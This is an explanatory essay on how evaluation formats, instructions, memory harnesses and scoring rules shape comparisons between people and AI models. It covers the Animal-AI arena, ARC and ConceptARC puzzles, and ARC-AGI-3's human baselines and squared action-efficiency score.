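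A language model has to estimate the angle and distance from a still image and write them as numbers. The instructions told it not to turn by less than 25 degrees and to give only one movement command at a time. To turn 12 degrees to the right while following them, it would have to turn 42 degrees right, look at the new image, and turn 30 degrees back. That uses two of its 30 scripts before it moves forward. It then has to guess how far to go, allowing for the momentum that carries the ball a little further than the distance it writes.

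Mecattaf and colleagues often saw models nearly line up with the food, miss it slightly and have to turn around. A model that turned 180 degrees could also miss food halfway through the turn, because it received no images while turning. The researchers accept that controlling the ball may have been harder than the reasoning in some tasks. The limit of 30 scripts added to the difficulty when a task had many rewards or needed many small adjustments.

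The commands made other parts of the task easier for language models. The arena paused while a model produced its answer, so the model lost no points for being slow, whereas a child lost points while deciding what to do. The model also needed no keyboard skills.

Some actions had no direct equivalent in the language models' commands. A child can wait by leaving the keys alone, and a learning agent can choose "no action", but the "Think" command did not make time pass in the arena. To wait for a sphere to roll down a ramp, a model had to turn or move. A full turn would use up 60 steps, but the model would have to work this out. It also could not follow a curve by moving and turning at the same time. The command language was not a fair match for the other two interfaces by Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's strict one-to-one standard.

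The walls, food and physics were the same for all three groups, but the speed, precision and length of control differed a great deal. Whether the groups had the same task therefore depends on what the examiner wants to measure. All three interfaces can test whether a participant understands that they must go around a barrier, but a test of how efficiently participants collect the food also measures these differences in control.

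The path a subject takes can help separate the two. A model that goes around the transparent barrier and then misses the sphere by one unit has probably understood the problem, but one that keeps writing "Go(15);" while facing the barrier probably hasn't. Both would count equally as failures in the success rate. The environment can record the subject's position at every step, so an examiner could score the detour separately from the final approach.

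As with the cell test, an even better check would keep the tasks and change the interface, by giving some children still images, written commands and a limit of 30 scripts. I expect the children's scores would fall more on tasks that need many small movements than on the transparent barrier.

### Since 2024

Mecattaf and colleagues published their work in the PRICAI conference proceedings in November 2025. The models described above all date from the first half of 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do in the arena.

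*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) tested a language model that made a decision at every time step, as a reinforcement learning agent did. The model received an image and a neutral description of the task, in which it had to deal with a predator that was not always in view. It reacted to threats it could see, but it was often reckless, as the learning agent was, and it lacked the subtler strategies of real mice. Step-by-step control was therefore not enough to make it behave like an animal, although the task differed from those in the 2024 comparison.

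*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) describes another task that people, learning agents and language models have all attempted. The subject explores a system to learn how its causes and effects are connected, then encounters the same structure in a new setting. People can transfer what they have learned after very little experience. The language models did so late or not at all, and earlier reinforcement learning agents failed badly. The task tests the reuse of knowledge, which the 2011 cell test largely left out.

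*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) presents a version of the arena in which the subject has limbs instead of a rolling ball for a body. Its movements are closer to a real animal's but harder to control, so a subject that cannot yet coordinate its legs may fail the barrier task without reaching the barrier.

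## The same puzzle as a picture or as text, with or without instructions

A language model in the Animal-AI arena had to see the food, plan a route and steer a ball, and it could fail at any of the three. Puzzles on a flat grid remove the steering. The best-known ones come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

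Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, set out the format. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts. Every puzzle has its own rule. Solvers need no language or specialist facts, but they do need some ideas that children acquire early, such as that a group of cells can form an object. (A later section covers Chollet's reasons for building a test on human knowledge.)

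### One grid in two formats

People see ARC grids as pictures, while language models usually receive them as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. Here is a tiny invented example in both formats:

| Input as a picture | Output as a picture | Input as text | Output as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛ | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| ⬛🟩🟩🟩⬛ | ⬛🟩🟩🟩⬛ | 0 3 3 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 0 |
| ⬛🟩⬛🟩⬛ | ⬛🟩🟨🟩⬛ | 0 3 0 3 0 | 0 3 4 3 0 |
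| ⬛🟩🟩🟩⬛ | ⬛🟩🟩🟩⬛ | 0 3 3 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 0 |
| ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛ | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

The rule is to fill the hole in the ring with yellow. A person sees the ring and its hole at a glance. A language model reads the rows one after another, as a sequence of 25 numbers. The hole is the 13th number, and the green cells directly above and below it are the 8th and the 18th. The model has to work out that these cells touch the hole. In a grid with 30 columns, each would be 30 places away from it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that people find ARC puzzles far more difficult as text.

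Text gives the exact colour of every cell and lets the solver count the rows without measuring. According to *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), models given a 20-by-20 grid as an image often confuse a cell with its neighbours, and they scored lower when ARC grids were converted into images.

Numbers also have an order, which colours don't. Green is 3 and yellow is 4, so a solver reading the text might decide to fill the hole with the ring's number plus one, which fits the example just as well as the intended rule. But if the next ring is blue, which is 1, the intended rule gives yellow and the addition rule gives red, which is 2. A second example with a different ring would show which rule is right, but nobody looking at the picture would think of adding one to green. The numbers suggest a rule that the colours don't, even though the two formats match cell for cell, much as a skull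 for Evil would have given people a hint in the anYnt test.

### Three models and people on ConceptARC

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the format matters. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different.

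The team gave the puzzles to three models as text and as images, with and without the ability to run Python code. A model had to return the finished grid and state its rule in words. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw pictures and drew their answers with an editing tool. These are the shares of correct grids, with the models at a medium level of reasoning effort:

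| | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

o3 would seem slightly better than people at these puzzles if an examiner used only text, but hardly able to do them if the examiner used only images.

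However, the image condition changed only the models' input. They still had to answer in numbers, so they had to convert every colour to a number and get the size of the grid right. They often got the size wrong. With Python, they could analyse the image using computer vision software, which probably explains o3's higher score.

The required format also affected the text scores. Claude sometimes put brackets around its rows or commas between them, and the official scoring counted these answers as wrong. When the team accepted them, Claude's score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost level with people. The human score also depends on how answers are counted. Beger and colleagues count only a person's first answer, whereas *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives people's accuracy on ConceptARC as 91%, against 25% for GPT-4.

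The team then read the rules and sorted them into three groups: rules that used the intended concept, rules that fit the examples in some other way, and rules that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

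With text and Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. But the team could not classify the rules behind another 19% (approximately) of people's correct grids. People therefore solved between 54% and 68% of the puzzles with the intended rule, compared with about 55% at most for o3, so the human lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to 13 percentage points.

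When given images, the models often found the right rule but failed to produce the right grid. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases the team checked, the grid at least agreed with the rule.

The study can't show whether the models used numerical shortcuts because of how they work or because they were given the puzzles as numbers. People saw the puzzles only as pictures. If they had worked from text, they might also have compared the sizes of the numbers, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

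### When the format is familiar

Q-learning would have done equally well in the anYnt test if the test's strings had been nonsense codes. Beger and colleagues tried a similar swap with GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits in ARC's public puzzles with ten symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. In two runs on the original ARC set, the model's score fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, it fell from about 23% to 17% and from about 23% to 13%.

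The puzzles were the same, with each digit replaced by its own symbol. The team suspects that training on ARC puzzles made the model rely too much on the standard digits. That is plausible, but the experiment was preliminary. A model might read the symbols less accurately even if it had never seen ARC, because arrays of digits are common in text, while arrays of punctuation marks are rare.

There is more direct evidence that models have learned the format. Chollet and colleagues gave ARC puzzles to Gemini 3 Deep Think as arrays of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. In its reasoning, the model still used ARC's colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Nothing in an array of digits connects 3 with green, so the model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material in its training data.

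A familiar format can give information that isn't in the puzzle. A model that recognises an ARC grid can start by looking for a rule about filling, moving or mirroring objects, while a person who has never seen one has to discover what sort of puzzle it is. Chollet and colleagues believe that this familiarity helps models, but they can't say by how much. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this, because they look like the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the interactive games that followed these puzzles, describes how a developer could prepare a model by having it invent millions of similar puzzles, checking its solutions automatically and training it on the reasoning that worked.

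### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Wang and colleagues tried to separate perception from reasoning by having a model describe each image in words, then solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. This raised GPT-4o's score on Mini-ARC, a puzzle set with smaller grids, from 8% to 20%. Another test required working out which objects make a board light up. A weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22% from the images alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions. GPT-4o scored 93% without descriptions. Most of the difference between the two models on this test seems to come from how well they perceive the images.

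These models are now old, but vision is still a relative weakness. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

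The 73% depends on the choice of questions. About 58% of them included an image, and the team had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. An AI model sorted the errors, though a second model's sorting gave 72%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which uses different visual questions, attributes 53% of failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the image did not directly show.

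Kelly and colleagues also found that people were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on questions about arithmetic and following rules, while the reverse was true of models. Whether people or models score higher on a test can therefore depend on its mix of pictures and text.

More reasoning effort helps much less with weaknesses in vision than with those in mathematics and rule-following. Kelly and colleagues used a strict score, which counts a question as correct only if a model answers all four versions of it correctly on all four tries. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

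An image is sometimes the better format for a model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that on the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up all its actions when given the grid as numbers, but needed only six when given an image. This was one attempt at one level, so it shows only that the best format can vary by task.

### A grammar test with and without examples

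Instructions and practice are also part of the interface, because they tell a subject what the task is. A dispute from 2022 and 2023 shows how much they can matter. It concerned sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The dog that the boys near the gate feed barks." The reader has to match the plural "boys" with "feed" while remembering that the singular "dog" needs "barks".

Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. Andrew Lampinen objected that the conditions were unequal. As Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the people were given substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences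 with more layers than people had faced.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people got a lot of preparation. Sixty-one Italian students read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Each of their two sessions began with 40 practice trials, and after every sentence the screen showed whether their answer was right. The language model, an older kind of neural network, got no such preparation. The researchers checked whether it assigned the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

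The models in this dispute are long out of date, but the problem is still relevant because a comparison can give people and a model unequal preparation, however capable the model is.

### Performance, competence and two kinds of bias

Millière and Rathkopf use such cases to distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how well a subject's behaviour meets a test's standard for success. Competence is the subject's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating.

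An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. Millière and Rathkopf take an example from Hu and Frank, who asked language models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. The models had to answer 1 or 2. Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences without asking a question, and this often produced better results. A model may give grammatical sentences higher probabilities and still be bad at answering questions about grammar, just as a person with locked-in syndrome may know an answer but be unable to write it down. An examiner can't read off a person's probabilities, so the more sensitive interface for the model has no human equivalent.

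A model can also score below its ability if it gets too little computation. On Kelly and colleagues' strict score, Gemini 3.6 Flash got 8.0% when it had to answer without reasoning first and 44.7% with high reasoning effort.

When researchers overlook such obstacles and take a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake auxiliary oversight. They describe it as one of two kinds of anthropocentric bias, which means applying human standards to models without good reason. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's mistakes as slips but expect near-perfect scores from models. People got 27% of the ConceptARC grids wrong on their first try, but researchers wouldn't conclude from this that people don't understand the concepts of inside and outside.

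Deciding what is auxiliary can be difficult. Researchers have disagreed about puzzles in which a solver continues a pattern of letters using an alphabet in a scrambled order. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse with the scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models were bad at. This defense holds only if counting is auxiliary rather than part of the ability being tested. Likewise, seeing the grid in an ARC puzzle is auxiliary if the test is about finding abstract rules, but not if the examiner wants to know whether a model can solve problems presented as images.

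The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's successful method because it differs from the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf's example is a model that has learned to add numbers by a general method that people don't use. They think a method should be judged by whether it works across a wide range of cases.

Many of the rules that Beger and colleagues class as unintended fail Millière and Rathkopf's own test, so labelling those rules unintended need not be mechanistic chauvinism. In one puzzle, Gemini sorted by colour number, which gave the wrong answer on the next grid. In another, Claude identified the lowest shape in a stack as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle, which happened to work but would fail with different shapes. Other cases are less clear. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether an empty area was connected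 to the edge of the grid. This is an unusual way to think about being outside, but it works for closed shapes of any size.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal representations as they solved 1,600 new puzzles of this kind in text form. The representations grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, rather than by the designers' concepts. That is a reasonable way to organise the puzzles, and it would be chauvinistic to hold it against the models. Their inconsistency is a better reason for doubt. The best model got 63% of the grids right on average, but no model solved all ten test grids in as many as 24% of the puzzles.

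These results show a problem with Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's method of taking each subject's highest score across interfaces, because that score can come from an interface that allows shortcuts. The method would choose text over images for o3, but more than a quarter of o3's correct text answers came with rules that were unintended or wrong. An examiner who searches for the best interface also has to check how the subject gets its answers.

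### Can a helpful prompt give away the answer?

The same suspicion could apply to Lampinen's examples, which may have taught the models how to do the task rather than revealed what they could already do. Some prompts clearly give too much help, such as the advice about yellow and green spheres in the Animal-AI study.

The models had already been trained on vast amounts of English text, so a few examples probably did not teach them grammar. But the examples could have given them a pattern to copy, such as which noun goes with the last verb. The models' success with deeper nesting is evidence against simple copying, at least if the examples had fewer layers than the test sentences. Millière and Rathkopf describe no experiment that separates the two explanations.

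Such an experiment could compare prompts containing examples with nested clauses to prompts containing simple examples, such as "The dogs bark." The simple examples show that the task is to match verbs to nouns, but they contain no nested pattern to copy. If they raised the score just as much, the models probably needed only to know what the task was. If only the nested examples helped, the models might have been learning the pattern from the prompt.

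Wang and colleagues took a precaution of this kind with their picture puzzles. They had the model describe each image without seeing the others, so that a description couldn't reveal what the pairs had in common. They attribute the whole improvement to better perception. That goes a little too far, because they also prompted the model to pay attention to things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, which suggests where to look for the rule without revealing it.

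The same objection applies to help for people. Eighty practice trials and feedback on every sentence could have taught the Italian students to watch for a particular kind of mistake, as well as explaining the task. An examiner who withholds examples from a model because they might teach it something should also withhold the practice from people.

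## ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games for people and models

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles. It consists of 135 short video games. It avoids the dispute over examples and practice by giving neither to any player, human or machine. Each player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win.

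The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. After each action, the game returns a new grid, or several in a row if something moves across the screen. There are at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between actions, so a player loses no points by thinking slowly, whereas the children in the Animal-AI arena did. The closest thing to a reward is reaching the next level, whereas in the anYnt cell test a reward followed every move.

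Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial without words, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones. The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they accept some luck in the tutorials. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries. The games have codes like ls20 for names because an ordinary name might give away the goal.

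The designers also wanted every game to be new. They used a check that resembles Kolmogorov complexity, asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. If so, the games probably had too much in common. ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games and holds back 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. Like the earlier puzzles, all the games rely on ideas that children acquire early.

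### Did people and models get the same information?

The task is the same for everyone, but the interfaces differ:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| View | a coloured picture, with animations | grids of numbers from 0 to 15, as text |
| Controls | arrow or letter keys, space bar, mouse, undo shortcut | the name of an action, with two coordinates for a click |
| Instructions | the available actions, but nothing about the game | the available actions, and a prompt to win |
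| Memory | their own, without notes | whatever text the harness passes on |
| Limit | 20 to 30 minutes per game | five times the human baseline in actions per level |

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* claims that people and AI "received identical information". According to ARC Prize, both got the same "system prompt" and were told which actions were available, and neither was told that this was an ARC test.

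The claim holds for a single grid because the picture and the text match cell for cell. But as with the earlier puzzles, the text is much harder for a person to read, and one grid now contains 4,096 numbers. In a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, a commenter described eyesight as a "harness" that only people can use, and suspected that people would also score 0% if they had to work from the text. Chollet jokingly offered to test only robots that could come to the testing centre and use a keyboard, mouse and screen, which would be far harder for current AI.

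The technical report's stronger argument is that a model played one of the games almost perfectly using the same text format, with a harness that researchers had designed for the games. The format therefore did not make good play impossible, but it could still have made play harder, as it seems to have done in the single trial where Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with an image.

The controls differ more between people and models than the grids do. ARC Prize's *Actions* lists the first four actions as up, down, left and right, and people can use the arrow keys for them. Someone who presses the up arrow expects something to move up. A model writes "ACTION1", and the published prompt does not explain what that does, although the model may have seen the documentation in its training data. If a model used four extra actions to find out, on a first level that takes people five, it would get 31%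 for that level instead of 100% under the scoring rule below. The loss is small because first levels have little weight in the total score, but under the anYnt team's rules the arrows would be a hint, much like a skull for Evil.

People and models cannot have received identical prompts either. The published prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explains how to write an action and tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, which would make no sense to a person at a keyboard. The technical report also states that people received no task-specific instructions.

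Memory is probably the largest difference. A person who works out a rule can still remember it ten moves later. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the original harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the moves and the model's brief notes, but dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that is room for only 42 grids. People had no notepad and also forget things, but nobody erased their reasoning after each key press. (The next section covers how much this affected scores.)

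### The people who set the standard

ARC Prize reports testing 458 people, while the technical report counts 486. Participants attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco, where the staff did not mention ARC Prize or AI. ARC Prize paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. They varied in age, education, income and occupation, and Chollet wrote on Hacker News that many were unemployed or underemployed.

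Each person had one attempt per game. They could restart the level they were on but not go back to an earlier one. After 20 minutes the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 they had to stop. People attempted an average of about nine games per session.

ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people solved each one. It does not mean that everyone did, or even that most people did. The results for the public games vary widely:

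| Game | Levels | Plays | Plays that solved every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 6 to 10 | 342 | 145 |

People therefore solved the whole game in 42% of plays and came close in many of the others. In bp35, for example, only two players finished, but four more cleared eight of the nine levels.

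A game could meet the two-person standard even if most people would fail it. If each person had only a 10% chance of solving a game, at least two out of ten would solve it about a quarter of the time. The team tried 414 candidate games in all. Developers revised the games that failed the standard, or ARC Prize left them out. The 100% human figure therefore reflects a condition for including a game and can't be compared with a model's score. The Decoder also warned at launch, in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, that the human and machine figures were not on the same scale.

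The 42% may also understate what people could do. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed probably gave up before time ran out. People earned $5 for each game they solved, which gave them a reason to leave a hard game for an easier one. The team excluded sessions in which people rushed through games, but less extreme cases would still have lowered the rate.

It is also unclear how well the public games represent the hidden ones. The technical report describes the private games as much harder for both people and AI. In its later testing policy, however, ARC Prize expects higher scores on the 55 games used to test commercial models than on the public set.

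### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on which levels it finishes and how many actions it needs. The score for a finished level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline for that level. A model that matches the baseline gets 100%. One that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

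The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The technical report uses a game with five levels as its example, although the real games have at least six. The weights then add up to 15:

| What the model does in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes every level with the baseline number of actions | 100% |
| Finishes the first three levels with the baseline number | 6/15 = 40% |
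| Finishes every level with twice the baseline number | 25% |
| Finishes the first three levels with twice the baseline number | 10% |

The total score is the average over all the games. Chollet defended the scoring rule as fairly standard and based on SPL, a robot navigation measure that multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken. But SPL does not square that ratio. According to its software changelog, ARC Prize added the squaring and the level weights on 9 March 2026, shortly before the launch.

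### Scores below 1%

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions that any tester had needed, and no level could score more than 100%. The Decoder reported the first results under that rule. The April version of the technical report, which uses a more lenient rule, gives different figures:

| Model | Launch report | April technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
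| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

A more lenient rule can't lower the score for the same moves, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, perhaps a new run. The ranking of the models means little anyway. If every game had six levels, finishing only the first level at the human baseline would earn 1/21 of a game's points, or 4.8%. Doing that in about six of the 55 games would give Opus's score of 0.50%, and doing it in two or three would give GPT-5.4's 0.20%.

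These scores are out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026.

### Was the human baseline too high?

The launch rule drew criticism within hours. A user of X called scaling01 objected that ARC Prize was comparing models with the second-best person on each level instead of an average one. By scaling01's rough calculation, someone who solved 60% of the levels and took 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player would score

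$$\frac{0.6}{1.5^2} \approx 27\%$$

The 60% and the 1.5 were guesses, but the arithmetic shows how an ordinary person could fall far short of 100%.

Chollet replied that the testers were regular people, whereas many AI benchmarks use experts with PhDs. He added that even the best tester on a level used far more actions than necessary, and that most people on Hacker News would easily beat the baseline. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that ARC Prize had tested puzzle experts, but it doesn't address the point about averages, because the second-best of ten ordinary people is still much better than a typical person.

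Another commenter, Imnimo, more usefully asked what an "AI" would score if it played each game by copying the moves of a randomly chosen tester. OpenAI later used the official gameplay logs to estimate 48% for the average tester. momom2, a LessWrong user who complained that the technical report had no such analysis, estimated between 40% and 80% from the report's graphs, with some help from Claude. Both estimates are rough, and OpenAI had an interest in how its models compared. But even if the true figure were 27%, the models at launch were far behind people. The criticism matters more for a model that scores 50%. Readers might think it is half as good as a person when it may be about average.

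### The change to the median player

ARC Prize changed the rule on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with either four or five finishers the baseline is the third-lowest count.

One reason was luck, because in at least one level players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. If the second-best player had chosen well by chance, everyone who chose badly lost points. ARC Prize also found that a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score less than 100%, because beating the baseline earned no extra points.

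To fix the second problem, ARC Prize raised the most a level can earn. The technical report's formula for the new limit is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

which would allow a score of 1.15², or about 132%. The report's own text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* agrees with the text, since it allows at most 1.15 for a level, and so does the software changelog. The printed formula probably has the square in the wrong place.

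Suppose a model reaches the limit on the first four levels of a five-level game but takes twice the baseline number of actions on the last. It scores 85% with a limit of 115%, and would score 96.5% with a limit of 132%. With the same baseline, it would have scored 75% under the launch rule. The points above 100% on some levels can make up for a weak score on another, but not for an unfinished level, because a separate limit caps the game's score at the share of points assigned to the levels the model finished.

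ARC Prize reports that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. An increase that small is plausible for models that were scoring below 1%, but surprising for people. For example, if the second-best player took 20 actions on a level and the median player took 30, the median player's score on that level would have risen from 44% to 100%.

### Who is the median player?

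The new baseline excludes players who did not finish the level. In bp35, only two of the 14 players finished level 9, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for the level with the most weight. A median action count for all 14 would be undefined because 12 never finished the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the "median tested human" in its summary, but later explains that the median covers only players who completed the level.

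The standard gets stricter as a game goes on, because nearly everyone contributes to the baseline for an easy first level but only the most successful players contribute to the baseline for the last. The baseline is also less reliable where it counts most, because two or three people can't give a stable median. momom2 makes a similar complaint about noise, and notes that the baseline is close to the best possible play in some places and far from it in others.

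### The squared penalty

The technical report argues that an unsquared ratio would be too generous, because a player who took twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. ARC Prize had seen models win by trying a great many moves. In a 2025 preview competition, the two leading programs tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%.

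Squaring spreads the scores out and can also change which model scores higher. In the table above, a model that finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline but gets stuck after level 3 scores 40%. Without squaring, the first model would lead 50% to 40%. It is hard to say whether a model that learns slowly but finishes every level is more intelligent than one that learns quickly but gets stuck.

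Combining completion and efficiency also makes a low score hard to interpret. A model that finishes only the first level of every six-level game, matching the human baseline for actions, scores 4.8%. A model that finishes every level of every game but takes 4.5 times as many actions as people scores 4.9%. A critic on Hacker News objected to the scoring for this reason. Publishing both the score and the share of levels completed would solve the problem.

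The limit on actions makes the problem worse. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Chollet answered that this makes almost no difference, since a level finished at that point scores only 4%. That is true for the level itself, but a model stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, which carry most of the points. It might have needed six times the baseline to understand the game and then played the later levels as well as a person.

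The score for each game cannot exceed 100%, so a model that needs half as many actions as people gets the same score as one that just matches them. GPT-6 Astra, which beat the baseline on 96% of levels in one set-up, was already at the point where the score could not show further improvement.

### Counting actions but not thinking

In ARC-AGI-3, a click is one action for everyone. This makes an action a better common unit than it was in the Animal-AI arena, where a language model's single command could cover ten units of movement and a child's key press only a fraction of one. Counting actions also avoids a problem with Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's timed test, in which a fast program could build up a lead before a person had made a move.

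Action efficiency covers data, because a player who needs fewer actions has learned from less experience. It also covers risk in games where a wrong move can leave the player worse off. It does not cover time or computation, although the technical report presents it as one number that covers all four. ARC Prize does not count reasoning steps or tool calls, so a model could spend an hour simulating thousands of possible moves, make one, and score the same as a model that chose that move immediately.

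People can also think between moves without losing points, but they can't do so for long. Someone who spent a minute on each move would have only 20 to 30 moves before their time for that game ran out, and would have to keep the whole plan in their head. A model without that time limit can replace actions with computation much more freely.

The score leaves out computation, so it doesn't reflect large differences in cost. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, while GPT-6 Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. It publishes the cost of each run alongside the score, which is better than trying to include computation in the score. The score can then measure how much contact with a new game a player needs before it can win.

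The people may not have been playing as efficiently as they could. ARC Prize paid them for each game they solved, however many actions they took, and they had a time limit, so it often made sense to press a few keys and see what happened. Some did restart levels after finding a solution to play more efficiently, but most had little reason to save actions. If ARC Prize had paid people to use as few actions as possible and given them much more time, the baseline number of actions would probably have been lower, and any model that didn't comfortably beat it would have scored lower.

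## How stored context changes a model's score on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harnesses differed in how much of the model's earlier work they kept from one move to the next. The games, actions and scoring rule were the same.

### Between two moves

A language model keeps nothing between requests. Before every move, the harness has to send it whatever it is supposed to know about the game so far. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, describes in detail, works like this:

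1. The harness sends the instructions, the record of earlier turns and the current grid, all as text.
2. The model reasons in private, then writes a reply that names an action. The reply can also contain notes.
3. The harness plays the action and throws away the private reasoning.
4. It adds the reply and the new grid to the record, and drops the oldest turns once the record passes 175,000 characters.

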